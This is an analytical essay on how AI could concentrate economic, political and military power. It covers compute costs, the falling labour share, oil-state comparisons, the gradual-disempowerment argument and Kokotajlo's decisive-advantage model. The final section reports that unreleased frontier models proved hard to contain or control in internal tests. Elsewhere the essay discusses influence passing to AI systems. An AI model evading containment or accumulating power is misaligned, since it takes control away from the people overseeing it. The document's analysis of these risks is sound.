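The best-understood reason is that a model costs a great deal to develop and much less to copy. If development costs F, serving one customer costs c and there are n customers, the average cost per customer is

F / n + c.

A larger AI company spreads the computing power it uses for research and training over more customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 about evenly between research and training and serving users. At that ratio, a rival that did as much research and training but had half as many customers would need 50% more computing power per customer, and one with a tenth as many would need five and a half times as much.

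The same split shows why AI is less of a natural monopoly than ordinary software, where another copy costs almost nothing. Half of OpenAI's computing power went to serving users, and the amount needed for this grows with every customer. A small company can also avoid much of F by doing less research and staying a little behind the leaders.

Computing power is scarce, and spending more money does not quickly produce more of it. Three firms make all the fast memory that AI chips need. In the United States, a new power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection, according to Akimitsu. Companies that reserved chips, land and electricity early can decide who gets to use them. Economists call it foreclosure when the owner of such a bottleneck keeps competitors from using it. The expense also excludes almost everyone. OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to computing in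 2026, and Epoch AI puts the whole industry's capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year.

Users can also strengthen a leading developer. Their questions and corrections show where its model fails, and the improved model attracts more users. In his speech *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, US Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) draws on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra to describe how data, better models and computing power combine to create economies of scale and scope. Economies of scale favour the company with the most customers, and economies of scope let a leader in one market enter the next cheaply, because the same model can serve lawyers, programmers and shops.

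Barr adds that AI speeds up the development of AI, which he thinks could give the industry's leaders an unprecedented advantage. The advantage is larger if a company keeps its best model for its own researchers instead of selling it, because competitors then can't use the model in their research. Outsiders will also find it hard to tell how far ahead the company is.

Switching costs also give AI suppliers power over prices. A firm that has built its software, records and staff training around one supplier's model has to redo some of that work to leave, so the supplier can raise its price by almost as much as leaving would cost. An assistant that draws on years of someone's correspondence is hard to replace for similar reasons. Switching costs may be lower than they were for older software, because AI can do part of the conversion, but they are worth monitoring as more businesses hand over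 whole processes to AI.

None of this guarantees a monopoly. *AI and the Economy* (2026) points out that new technology has often made it easier for newcomers to enter a market while also giving successful firms the advantages of scale, and it finds both tendencies in AI.

### From wages to owners

Korinek and fellow economist Joseph Stiglitz distinguish two ways a technology that replaces workers can shift income. The innovators earn a surplus, and the technology changes wages and returns to capital across the economy, even for people who never use it. Competition can shrink the innovators' surplus, but it does much less for workers, because a cheaper substitute for their labour pushes wages down further. Labour's share of income could therefore fall even if many AI companies compete, with the gains spread among customers and owners of property generally.

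The American labour share has fallen. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, puts it at 63.9% in early 2000, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported 52.7% for the third quarter of 2026. A broader measure, pay and benefits as a share of all domestic income, was 49.6% in the same quarter. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of domestic income.

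Most of the eleven-point fall in workers' share of income came too early for today's AI to explain it. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows the share mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010, so about seven of the eleven points had been lost by then. But the share has recently fallen quickly, losing a full point between the first and third quarters of 2026, and corporate profits rose 9% in the second quarter alone.

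Economists disagree about how much of the long decline in labour's share of income to blame on market power. In the research that Akimitsu reviews, David Autor and colleagues connect the decline with the growth of a few highly profitable "superstar" firms. Simcha Barkai found that the shares of labour and capital fell together while pure profits rose. This suggests that firms were raising prices further above their costs, because replacing workers with machines would have raised capital's share. However, Lanier Benkard and colleagues found that concentration in the typical narrowly defined product market declined between 1994 and 2019. Economists can attribute some of the decline in labour's share to dominant firms, but they don't know how much, and they know even less about AI's part in it.

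Income that moves from wages to profits goes to people who own property, which is very unequally distributed in America. According to Barr, the poorer half of households holds less than 3% of household wealth, and the richest 0.1% holds 15%. If profits reach households in proportion to their wealth, then for every $100 that moves from wages to profits, the poorer half gets less than $3 and the richest 0.1%, which is still more than 100,000 households, gets $15.

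Often, fewer people control an AI company than profit from it. A pension fund's shares bring it income but little say in what the company builds. Some technology companies give their founders shares with extra votes, so one person can control the company while receiving a modest part of its profit. Tracing power over a company therefore requires finding out who can appoint and dismiss its board.

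Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that when Barr returned to the subject in November, he thought much would depend on whether AI companies keep competing until the technology becomes cheap and available everywhere, as the internet did. Otherwise, the gains could go to the owners of a few winning companies. He adds in IANS's *US* (2026) that AI has so far displaced relatively few workers and that competition has kept access fairly broad.

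### What spreads the gains

Developers often overtake one another in model quality, and customers can usually get a nearly equivalent model from a competitor. Akimitsu counted 164 frontier models released in 2025, about three a week, of which 79 came from Chinese organisations and 68 from American ones.

Most of the major Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can download, run and modify these open-weight models. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of the activity on OpenRouter in July 2026. The best of them are still some months behind the best American models, but for a great deal of everyday work this makes no difference. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears*, slightly overstates their progress in reporting that they have caught up, and adds that they did so at a far lower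 cost.

Open weights limit both kinds of power in the chain. A developer cannot charge much more for a closed model than customers would pay to run a free one that is almost as good. And once customers have downloaded an open model, nobody can cut them off from it.

Open-weight models do less to offset the concentration of economic power than their usage figures suggest. Because they are cheap, their two-thirds share of activity may bring in much less than two-thirds of the revenue. Users still need computers to run them, and the chips in those computers come from the most concentrated part of the supply chain. Nvidia and Microsoft, which both want American developers to publish weights, also sell the chips and cloud services that these models run on. Only a few companies supply new open-weight models. If they stopped publishing weights, existing copies would still work but would soon fall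 behind. Almost all frontier developers are also in two countries. Akimitsu calculates an HHI of about 490 for these developers when counted by organisation, and a provisional figure of more than 5,500 when counted by country.

The companies disagree on whether wide access is desirable. Wheatley reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, fears a future in which a handful of companies or people control AI, and expects anxiety about AI escaping human control to help bring it about. Anthropic, which has pressed for more government regulation, declined in July to endorse open-weight models. OpenAI keeps its most powerful models closed as well. There are real grounds for disagreement, because open weights also put dangerous abilities within reach of more people, but each company's position suits its business.

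Users gain directly when AI is cheap. In one experiment that Barr describes, professionals with degrees completed short writing assignments 40% faster with AI, and the quality of their work rose by 18%. Those who had done worst without help improved the most. Gains like these go to workers and their employers and do not appear in the AI company's accounts. But they do little to reduce dependence, because people can benefit enormously from a service and still have no say in how its owners run it.

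Concentration may also slow the innovation that made the leaders successful. *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (Frey, 2025) argues that breakthroughs come from many people trying different things, and that central control works best for refining what already exists. The Soviet Union put its microelectronics industry in Zelenograd, a centrally managed city, and missed the computer revolution. Japanese industry excelled at improving production but lost ground when the important advances moved to software. In the United States, the authorities forced open the markets that IBM and AT&T had dominated, and new companies entered.

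These cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of concentration, and the Soviet economy had many other problems. If Frey is right, though, the consequences for power are mixed. A dominant company or country that stops innovating may lose its position to an outsider, as Japanese firms did. Where there is no outsider, slower innovation protects whoever is already in charge. Slower innovation would also hold down economic growth, so growth statistics might look ordinary even if a few companies ran the economy.

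### Telling a passing lead from an entrenched one

A company can lose market share while becoming much more important in the economy, so a falling share can be a misleading sign that its lead is fading. Amazon's share of the cloud market fell by three percentage points in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but its cloud sales rose 39%.

OpenAI's computing power grew about seventeenfold in the two years to the end of 2025, which means it added about 94% of its capacity in that time. When capacity grows that fast, an early lead doesn't last long. The leaders have to keep buying or renting computers to keep their position, and a newcomer with enough money can catch up in a couple of years. SpaceX and Anthropic both entered the top ten cloud providers for the first time in 2026, with market shares that imply quarterly revenue of roughly $5 billion and $3 billion respectively. If growth in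 computing power slowed, older capacity would make up more of the total and early leads would matter more, so a slowdown in AI could make its present owners harder to dislodge.

John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, told Haranas that many newcomers will find it very hard to make a profit and that he expects consolidation. During a boom, investors keep unprofitable companies alive, so the number of competitors is a poor guide to how many will remain after a crash. Some competitors may not be fully independent even now. Frey notes that the largest technology companies have been buying stakes in promising AI start-ups, and the HHI counts a start-up and its part-owner as separate firms.

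A company's lead looks entrenched when it survives a change of technology that should have let competitors in, when its profits stay high for years and nobody new enters the market, or when competitors can operate only with its computers, licences or consent. By these standards, ASML and TSMC are well entrenched and the model developers are not. The big cloud companies are somewhere in between, and the main reason for concern about them is their growing share of the world's AI computing power.

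### When market power becomes political power

In Akimitsu's summary, economist Luigi Zingales argues that market power gives a company both the means and the motive to seek political influence, which then protects its market power. Standard Oil is the classic example. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites who lose a formal privilege can compensate by investing in informal influence, so a reform may change less than its text suggests.

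But a monopoly in one market does not automatically give a company power over anything else. ASML has no competitor for its most advanced chipmaking machines, yet governments still decide which countries it may sell them to. Its monopoly mostly gives those governments leverage, much as gallium does for China. Concentration at the start of the supply chain may therefore give more power to a few states than to a few shareholders.

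Cloud companies and model developers have smaller market shares but more ways to turn them into political power, because governments are among their customers. A ministry that runs its tax office or intelligence analysis on one company's systems will find that company difficult to regulate. The company has more leverage the longer the ministry would need to switch suppliers, and more still if the state also relies on the company's taxes. Competition among suppliers reduces this leverage only if the ministry can still switch.

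The AI industry's wealth has not so far stopped voters from opposing it. Reuters reports that a backlash against the rapid construction of AI infrastructure helped swing the American midterm elections of November 2026. But the backlash may not disperse economic power. If it makes new data centres harder to build, AI computing power will become scarcer and more valuable, which will benefit the companies that already own most of the world's supply.

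## Checking whether governments still depend on their citizens

A government that can fund itself by taxing a few AI companies depends less on everyone else. According to one influential account, rulers share power when they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. If that account is right, a decline in a government's dependence on its citizens is a warning that their rights may weaken, even while elections continue and the economy grows at its usual rate.

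### Why elites conceded the vote

The best-known version comes from the economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2000). In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, they examine why nineteenth-century elites extended the franchise (the right to vote) to poorer people who would probably tax them. Taxes did rise in Britain, from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites feared revolution and could not always prevent it with payments, because the poor had no reason to believe the payments would continue once the danger had passed. With the vote, the poor could set future taxes themselves.

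In their model, the poor can threaten revolt only in some years. Let y be a poor person's ordinary yearly income, D the largest yearly gain that the elite can give that person by taxing and redistributing, and q the chance of a threat in any given year. People value next year's income at β times this year's. In a year of unrest, a promise to pay D whenever the poor are threatening is then worth as much as a steady income of

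y + D × (1 − β(1 − q)).

Democracy is worth y + D a year to the poor, because they vote for the transfer every year. Suppose y is 100, D is 50, β is 0.9, and unrest comes in three years out of ten. Democracy is then worth 150, and occasional payments are worth 118.5. If the poor could expect the equivalent of 130 a year from a revolution, the elite has to concede the vote. If they could expect 115, payments are enough. If they could expect less than 100, the elite doesn't have to offer anything. So as people slowly lose the ability to revolt, rulers might offer them money instead of political rights, and later offer neither.

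More frequent threats of unrest can also make the elite less likely to extend the vote, because citizens have more reason to believe its promise of payments. With unrest in eight years out of ten, occasional payments are worth 141 and the elite keeps power. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, got a welfare state while Britain and France extended the vote.

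British history fits the theory fairly well. Earl Grey, introducing the reform that became law in 1832, told parliament that its principle was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". In the 1850s, when there was less unrest, Lord John Russell tried several times to extend the vote further, but most of the House of Commons saw no need. After an economic downturn and riots in Hyde Park, parliament passed the 1867 reform, which expanded the electorate from 1.4 to 2.5 million. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class also contributed.

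In *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014), Aidt and Jensen tested the theory on European countries between 1820 and 1938. Nobody can directly observe how threatened a government felt, so they used revolutionary events in other countries as a substitute. One extra event somewhere in Europe was associated with a 75% increase in the odds of a voting reform in neighbouring countries. If the chance of reform had been 4%, that would raise it to nearly 7%. They controlled for income, education, war and many other factors, and calculated that unmeasured differences between countries would have to matter at least 2.5 times as much as the measured ones to explain the whole result. Revolutions also spread ideas, which are hard to control for completely, but the result is still good evidence that fear played a part. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*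 describes a similar link in sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2007.

In Aidt and Jensen's model, rulers can also use repression. They prefer to concede the vote only if repressing people would leave them worse off than democracy would. If repression became easier, rulers could therefore stop making concessions even if people were as angry and well organised as before.

Acemoglu and Robinson's model explains why rulers gave rights to people who had none, but not whether rulers would take those rights back if AI removed the original reason for granting them. It assumes that people who have the vote never lose it, because excluding them again would be difficult once political parties exist.

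### Three arguments that automation reverses the bargain

AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel takes that further step in his essay *Is Democracy a Fad?* States have existed for about five thousand years, and nearly all were dictatorships until the last two centuries. Trends of that length have often reversed, as the rise of democracy in ancient Greece did.

Garfinkel builds on Acemoglu and Robinson's later work to explain why industry favoured democracy. Landowners had much to fear from poor voters, who could vote to divide estates among themselves. Industrialists had less to fear, because factories are harder to divide, their owners can threaten to build the next one elsewhere, and educated workers make them more profitable. Denying people the vote also became riskier, because workers lived close together in cities, armies needed conscripts, and unrest could disrupt long supply chains.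 Widespread automation would remove most of these reasons to accept democracy. Strikes and resistance to conscription would lose their force, while people without work would have strong reason to vote for radical redistribution. Garfinkel would bet against democracy in the very long run, though he warns that such theories are hard to confirm and leave out culture.

For most of those five thousand years, rulers depended entirely on farmers and soldiers but gave them no vote. This complicates the whole account, because being needed is clearly not enough to give people political power. They also have to be able to organise, and to refuse to work or fight without starving or being killed first.

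Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from governments to economies and cultures. They make six claims:

1. These systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing about them guarantees it.
2. People keep them that way deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
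3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, for example when companies use their wealth to change the rules.
6. If all the systems drift in this way, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, perhaps permanently.

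Nobody has to plan any of this. Each company or ministry that hands work to AI has a good reason of its own, and those that hold back fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly that influence will pass to AI systems, but their reasoning about the state applies equally if a few people control those systems. The sixth claim is much more ambitious than the others, and somebody judging whether power is concentrating dangerously doesn't need to settle it. They can focus on the third claim, which most of the argument depends on and which, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, has no direct precedent.

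Drago and Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that powerful organisations have an incentive to look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten the organisation's hold on power. In their example, states build schools because educated citizens pay more tax. Once AI does the work more cheaply, the school no longer pays for itself. They answer the common objection that parents will always want human teachers by pointing out that somebody still has to fund the school.

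None of these arguments depends on explosive growth. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores an extreme case in which AI breaks the mutual dependence between elites and workers, and output may even shrink. He regards this as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome.

### How strikes, taxes and votes lose force

A strike works by costing the employer more than a settlement would. If AI can cover 80% of the strikers' work and the remaining 20% can wait, each day of the strike costs the employer a fifth of what it used to. The strikers would have to stay out five times as long to do the same damage, on the same savings. Companies that can credibly threaten to automate the remaining work may not face a strike at all.

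Taxes also give people leverage, though less obviously. Governments rely on most taxpayers to declare their income and pay without being forced, and they collect more when people are healthy, educated and willing to start businesses. A government that gets its revenue from a dozen companies bargains with those companies instead. Redistribution can replace lost wages, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that it also makes citizens depend on the state for income, when the state used to depend on theirs. A government can then threaten to withhold payments from its opponents.

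People keep the right to vote when they lose their jobs, but somebody has to make a defeated leader leave. Officials can help by ignoring the leader's orders, workers by shutting down the capital, and soldiers by staying in their barracks. If machines do these people's work, the election result depends more on the leader's willingness to obey it. Well before that point, a government can keep holding elections while paying less attention to what voters want, because it risks less by disappointing them.

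This last link is the least certain, because politicians who have to win elections need votes even from people who pay no tax. Parties compete for the votes of pensioners and the unemployed. The argument that automation weakens the vote therefore depends on someone first being able to manipulate, ignore or cancel elections.

### Evidence from oil states

Oil provides the closest thing to a test. A "rentier state" gets much of its income from a natural resource instead of from its people's work. *Was the End of the Cold War the Beginning of the Oil Curse?* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2018) describes the result as "no taxation, no representation". The political "resource curse" is the claim that such income keeps countries authoritarian.

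Early studies mostly compared countries and found that those with more oil were less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that the countries also differ in lasting ways that these studies had not measured. For instance, a country with weak institutions might fail to develop other industries, and so end up both dependent on oil and badly governed. They therefore compared each country with itself over time, using data from 1800 to 2006, and found no sign that oil made countries less democratic.

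In *The big oil change* (2014), Andersen and Ross reexamined the same data and models and concluded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but that there had been a pronounced curse since about 1980. They attribute the change to governments in developing countries taking control of their oil industries during the 1970s. Before that, much of the money had gone to foreign companies, so it could not make rulers less dependent on their citizens. Lall later replaced the missing figures in Haber and Menaldo's data with statistical estimates, which reversed Haber and Menaldo's conclusion and supported the claim of a curse after the nationalisations. The timing does not settle whether the nationalisations were the cause, because the end of the Cold War also changed which dictators could survive.

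Declining oil production offers a different kind of test. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries whose output fell for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them had become more democratic. Many countries without oil were also becoming more democratic, but the producers' democracy scores rose further. After 15 years, they had gained an average of 9 percentage points relative to other countries, and the larger producers had gained about 20. Lasting differences between countries cannot easily explain this change, because it followed the fall in output. However, a collapse in revenue can bring down a government for other reasons, including economic hardship.

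On balance, the evidence favours a resource curse since about 1980, at least for countries that were not yet democracies. The evidence is less informative about existing democracies, where most people worried about AI live. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti in which most states became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy with a capable civil service for decades before it found oil. Its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per inhabitant.

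Autocrats also differ in how well they provide for their citizens. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had the same ruler for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog, the political scientists whose comparison Drago and Laine quote, argue that rulers spend on welfare according to the threats they perceive to their rule, which is close to Acemoglu and Robinson's theory. This means that good public services are poor evidence of political influence, since Omanis received much better healthcare without gaining the power to replace their sultan.

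The comparison with oil is imperfect because an AI company, unlike an oil well, may be able to move its profits or data centres abroad. A government that lives on AI taxes might therefore depend less on its citizens but more on a few owners. AI could also reduce a government's dependence on its citizens further than oil does, because oil replaces them only as a source of money. Oil states still need people to run ministries and police the streets, and some to pump the oil, but Drago and Laine expect AI and robots to take over these jobs too. If they are right, even Norway's experience is only partly reassuring, because the Norwegian state has always needed its citizens' work.

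### Mass armies and political rights

States that needed millions of soldiers had a reason to keep the population healthy, literate and reasonably loyal, and armed men who had risked their lives were well placed to demand the vote. The counts in Boix's *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism* (2023) look consistent with this. By 1914, about a fifth of independent states held competitive elections in which all men could vote. After the First World War, 42% did (28 countries).

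But the war also destroyed empires, created new states and brought a revolution in Russia that frightened governments across Europe. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute Germany's democracy of 1919 to the threat of revolution that followed the army's collapse. Aidt and Jensen, who tried to separate these influences, report only "some evidence" that war brought voting reforms, but firmer evidence that the threat of revolution did.

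By 1940, the number of such democracies had fallen from 28 to 13 through domestic breakdown and war, even though governments needed soldiers as much as ever. Dictatorships also raised enormous conscript armies. The need for soldiers may help people win rights when the state is weak, but it has not reliably protected those rights afterwards.

External danger can also lead governments to redistribute wealth without democracy. South Korea redistributed half of its farmland in the 1949 reform, and Taiwan about a quarter between 1949 and 1953, partly because both governments feared that communists would exploit rural unrest. Acemoglu and Robinson note that neither country became a democracy until much later. Kulveit and colleagues think the need for educated workers helped bring democracy to both.

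### Whether people would resist in time

Jedlička, who expects the public to mobilise against AI, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* barely discusses open conflict because Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI-equipped security forces would prevent a revolution. He also doubts that the loss of influence would be global, because countries with such different policies are unlikely to follow the same path. The European Union regulates AI more strictly and has stronger protections for workers, the Chinese Communist Party controls deployment, and the United States relies more on voluntary rules.

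Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots against threshing machines in the 1830s. Neither movement stopped the machines, but Acemoglu and Robinson list both among the unrest that led to the reform of 1832. The protesters may therefore have helped to extend the vote, though mainly to the middle class. Jedlička adds that the workers AI now threatens are often skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than farm labourers did. Screenwriters have already gone on strike for rules on the use of AI.

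The best reply for Kulveit and colleagues is that resistance depends on the same leverage that automation reduces. British landowners took the riots seriously because they could not run the country without the rioters or easily suppress them all. A similar protest in a largely automated economy would put less pressure on the government. Differences between countries also may not last if those that restrict AI become poorer or militarily weaker than their rivals.

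This makes the timing of resistance crucial. On the smooth path in the worked example, other people's incomes rise for 25 years, so the economic grievance that might mobilise them comes late. Jedlička acknowledges that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupts them, and that a government that crushes a revolt may emerge stronger. His critique is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable or would be the same everywhere, but it does not establish that people would act while they still had the means to succeed.

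### Whether partial automation is enough

On the smooth path, growth stays normal largely because some essential tasks still need people. Those people could keep a lot of leverage. In the earlier strike example, the 20% of the work that AI couldn't cover could wait. But if that 20% includes keeping the power on or approving every payment, a strike stops everything. Automating the other 80% may even help the strikers, since fewer people have to agree to walk out.

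But this leverage belongs to the people who do the remaining work. If they make up 2% of a country's workforce and earn average wages, doubling their pay costs 2% of all wages, which is a cheap way to keep them loyal. Doubling everyone's pay would cost fifty times as much. Oil states have long bought the loyalty of key groups such as the army and prominent families. A ruler who depends on a small, well-paid group is less secure than one who depends on nobody, but the rest of the population gains little from this unless some of that group side with them.

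Boix's history of labour and capital also suggests that the kind of work people do matters as much as the amount. Early factories needed many unskilled workers, who were easy to replace, and full democracy was still unattainable. Twentieth-century factories needed people who could read instructions and repair machines. Wages rose, incomes became more equal, and owners found democracy easier to accept. Since then, computers have favoured highly skilled workers and made much routine work redundant, which he connects with the political strains of recent decades. He adds that none of this is automatic, because governments in rich countries have considerable room to compensate those who lose.

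Boix thinks that high inequality made elites resist democracy, while in Acemoglu and Robinson's model it makes revolt more attractive and so can force concessions. If automation makes incomes more unequal, it could therefore lead elites either to resist democracy or to make concessions, and the outcome would depend heavily on the cost of repression.

Partial automation seems enough to weaken most people's bargaining position, but not enough to free a government from depending on people. The danger is that it might come to depend on very few of them. The loss of bargaining power may also be slow to show up in pay. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise for a while as machines take over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. The remaining workers can earn high wages while everyone else steadily loses influence.

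### What an assessor should measure

The first thing to check is where a government gets its revenue. Drago and Laine suggest comparing its sources with those of resource-rich states. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. In the worked example, if the state taxes all income at the same rate, the growing group's share of revenue equals its share of income. That share would pass 11.5% after 12 years, 30% after 26 and 75% after 39.

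These thresholds need careful interpretation. The Democratic Republic of Congo gets about a third of its revenue from mining, nearly the same share as Norway gets from oil, but the two countries are governed very differently. If the group in the example also pays lower tax rates than everyone else, its share of revenue would understate its importance. A more useful figure is the smallest number of taxpayers who together provide half of all revenue, along with an estimate of how easily they could leave. An assessor should also record how strong the courts, political parties and civil service were before the revenue changed, since that seems to explain Norway's different outcome.

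Strikes offer the best evidence of how much leverage workers still have. For each large strike, assessors can record how much output fell, how much of the work AI covered, how long the employer held out and what the strikers won. If strikes repeatedly caused little disruption and ended in defeat, that would show lost leverage sooner than employment figures would. Inside government, assessors can estimate how many people would have to refuse to cooperate to stop tax collection, benefit payments or the courts, and how long it would take to replace them with other staff or machines.

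Kulveit and colleagues also propose tracking AI's role in making policy and deciding legal cases, and whether elections and other democratic procedures still influence outcomes. Their suggestion to measure the complexity of laws is less convincing, because laws have grown more complex for many reasons. A more direct test is to record who gets their way when most voters and the largest taxpayers disagree. One defeat for voters means little, but a government that sides with its largest taxpayers more often as their share of revenue grows is probably becoming less dependent on its voters.

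Spending on schools and hospitals should also be recorded, but it doesn't measure rights, since Oman increased it without granting them. A fall in this spending while revenue is growing would be more informative, because it would suggest that the government no longer expects a return from investing in its people or fears their anger. How much it has to fear depends on how many soldiers and police officers could still refuse an order, and on whether machines could replace them.

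## Assessing technological leads and control of armed force

AI could concentrate military power in two ways. A country or company could dominate the rest of the world, but this would require a large lead, which is hard to build without very fast technological change. A few people could also gain sole command of the force that their own state already has. This requires no lead over other countries, because a government that replaces its soldiers with machines has less to fear from its own people, even if rival governments do the same and it gains no advantage over them.

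### A lead built on secrets

Kokotajlo argued that a gradual takeoff could still give one project a decisive strategic advantage, and he started from how quickly weapons become obsolete. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were no match for the iron-hulled steamships of 1860. He borrowed the Elo ratings of chess, in which a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time, and guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had a 400-point advantage over the entire world of 1910. He used this guess as evidence that a thirty-year lead would be enough for conquest, and that the lead needed would shrink to three years if the world were changing ten times as fast, or to about four months if it were changing a hundred times as fast.

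Kokotajlo used a simple model to answer the objection that no project could out-innovate the rest of the world. In the model, several projects discover innovations, each at its own rate, and choose whether to publish or hoard them. Each project can use its own hoarded innovations and all public ones. The leader stays ahead as long as it hoards more than any single rival. Suppose the world publishes 900 innovations a year, the leader hoards 100 and its closest rival hoards 80. The leader finds less than a tenth of the total, yet its lead grows by 20 innovations a year. If innovations also speed up research, the lead grows even faster.

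An AI project can use a technological lead to gain power only if it keeps its innovations secret. England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out. Kokotajlo thought that an AI project would leak less than a whole economy and would have to keep its secrets for only a few years. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States did. The leading project also wouldn't have to sell its innovations to survive, because investors or a parent company could pay for years of losses, as DeepMind's did.

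He also considered whether the others would unite against the leader. He expected coalitions to have trouble sharing AI research, because the research relies on a few talented people talking face to face. If a coalition succeeded, it would be just another project that might come to dominate.

### The mistake in the argument

In his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo explained that he had confused two measures of a lead. One is the number of innovations that the leader has and the follower lacks. The other is the time the follower needs to catch up:

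lead in years = lead in innovations / innovations the follower gains per year.

In his model, the lead grows when measured in innovations. But his argument about conquest depends on the lead in years lasting, and that lead shrinks automatically when everyone innovates faster.

If projects gain 100 innovations a year, a leader that is three years ahead has 300 secrets. If the pace rises to 1,000 a year, the follower can match those 300 in less than four months. To be three years ahead again, the leader needs 3,000 secrets, which would have been a thirty-year lead at the old pace. Keeping a three-year lead as innovation speeds up is therefore almost as hard as extending one to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century.

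The table shows how long the leader would need to get from 300 secrets to 3,000. The figures are illustrative and assume that the leader hoards everything it finds, that nothing leaks, and that the follower has no secrets of its own.

| Innovations per year | Lead that 3,000 secrets give | Time needed if the leader finds 10% of innovations | Time needed if it finds 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 years | 270 years | 90 years |
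| 1,000 | 3 years | 27 years | 9 years |
| 10,000 | about 4 months | 2.7 years | 11 months |

The leader would do somewhat better if its secrets also sped up its own research. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the time gap stays at three seconds. This represents the case where all projects keep all their research secret. If 90% of the acceleration instead comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, which represents public research, the time gap shrinks dramatically.

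He still thought that leads of a few months to three years were fairly common, and that such a lead would give a decisive advantage if progress were fast enough. He also thought that a single company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain that advantage. But in the discussion below the review, he accepted that his correction led to something close to the opposite of his original conclusion, at least where many projects share in the progress.

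One commenter there suggested that AI technology might speed up much more than spying and leaking do, since those depend on people. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader, but didn't know whether it would help enough.

The top row of the table is the natural starting point for the smooth path, and in that row a modest lead falls far short of dominance. This conclusion is weakened by the fact that economic growth doesn't measure the pace of military innovation. If weapons research sped up tenfold while hospitals and construction did not, the second row would fit military technology while the first still fit the wider economy. Even then, the leader would need many years of nearly perfect secrecy to achieve dominance.

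### What nuclear weapons change

Most of Kokotajlo's examples of easy conquest come from before 1945. Since then, a state has been able to protect itself with nuclear weapons, even against an attacker that is stronger in every other way, provided that some of the weapons would survive a surprise attack.

An attacker would therefore have to destroy practically all of the defender's warheads at once. Suppose there are 200 warheads and an attack has a 98% chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. On average four survive, and the chance that none survives is less than 2%. With a 99.9% chance of destroying each warhead, there is still an 18% chance that at least one survives. The attacker also can't rehearse the attack against the real target.

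A small lead in AI is unlikely to give anyone enough confidence to attack a nuclear-armed rival. A large one might, if AI could find submarines in sensor data or disrupt the communications needed for retaliation. The attacker would still have to build and deploy the sensors and interceptors, which takes years without explosive economic growth. During that time, the defender can add warheads, hide them better or improve its own AI.

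The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, yet it did not come to rule the world. This is only modest evidence that such a lead is hard to turn into world domination, because the United States had few bombs at first and its leaders may not have wanted to try.

Nuclear deterrence has gaps. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and the rest depend on an ally's promise or on nobody choosing to attack them. A state with better AI could also take over its rivals' markets, spy on their governments or bully their smaller neighbours without giving them a reason to launch. Nor do nuclear weapons protect people from their own government. States might also deter a rival from racing ahead by threatening to sabotage its AI projects.

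### Models that developers keep to themselves

Outsiders usually judge who is ahead in AI by comparing the products on sale. Cotra (2026) noted in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. But in November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the unreleased models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests.

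Withholding such a model may well be the responsible choice, but it still counts as hoarding in Kokotajlo's model, whatever the motive. Two companies whose public models are three months apart could have internal models that are a year apart or equally good, and neither customers nor rival governments could tell which.

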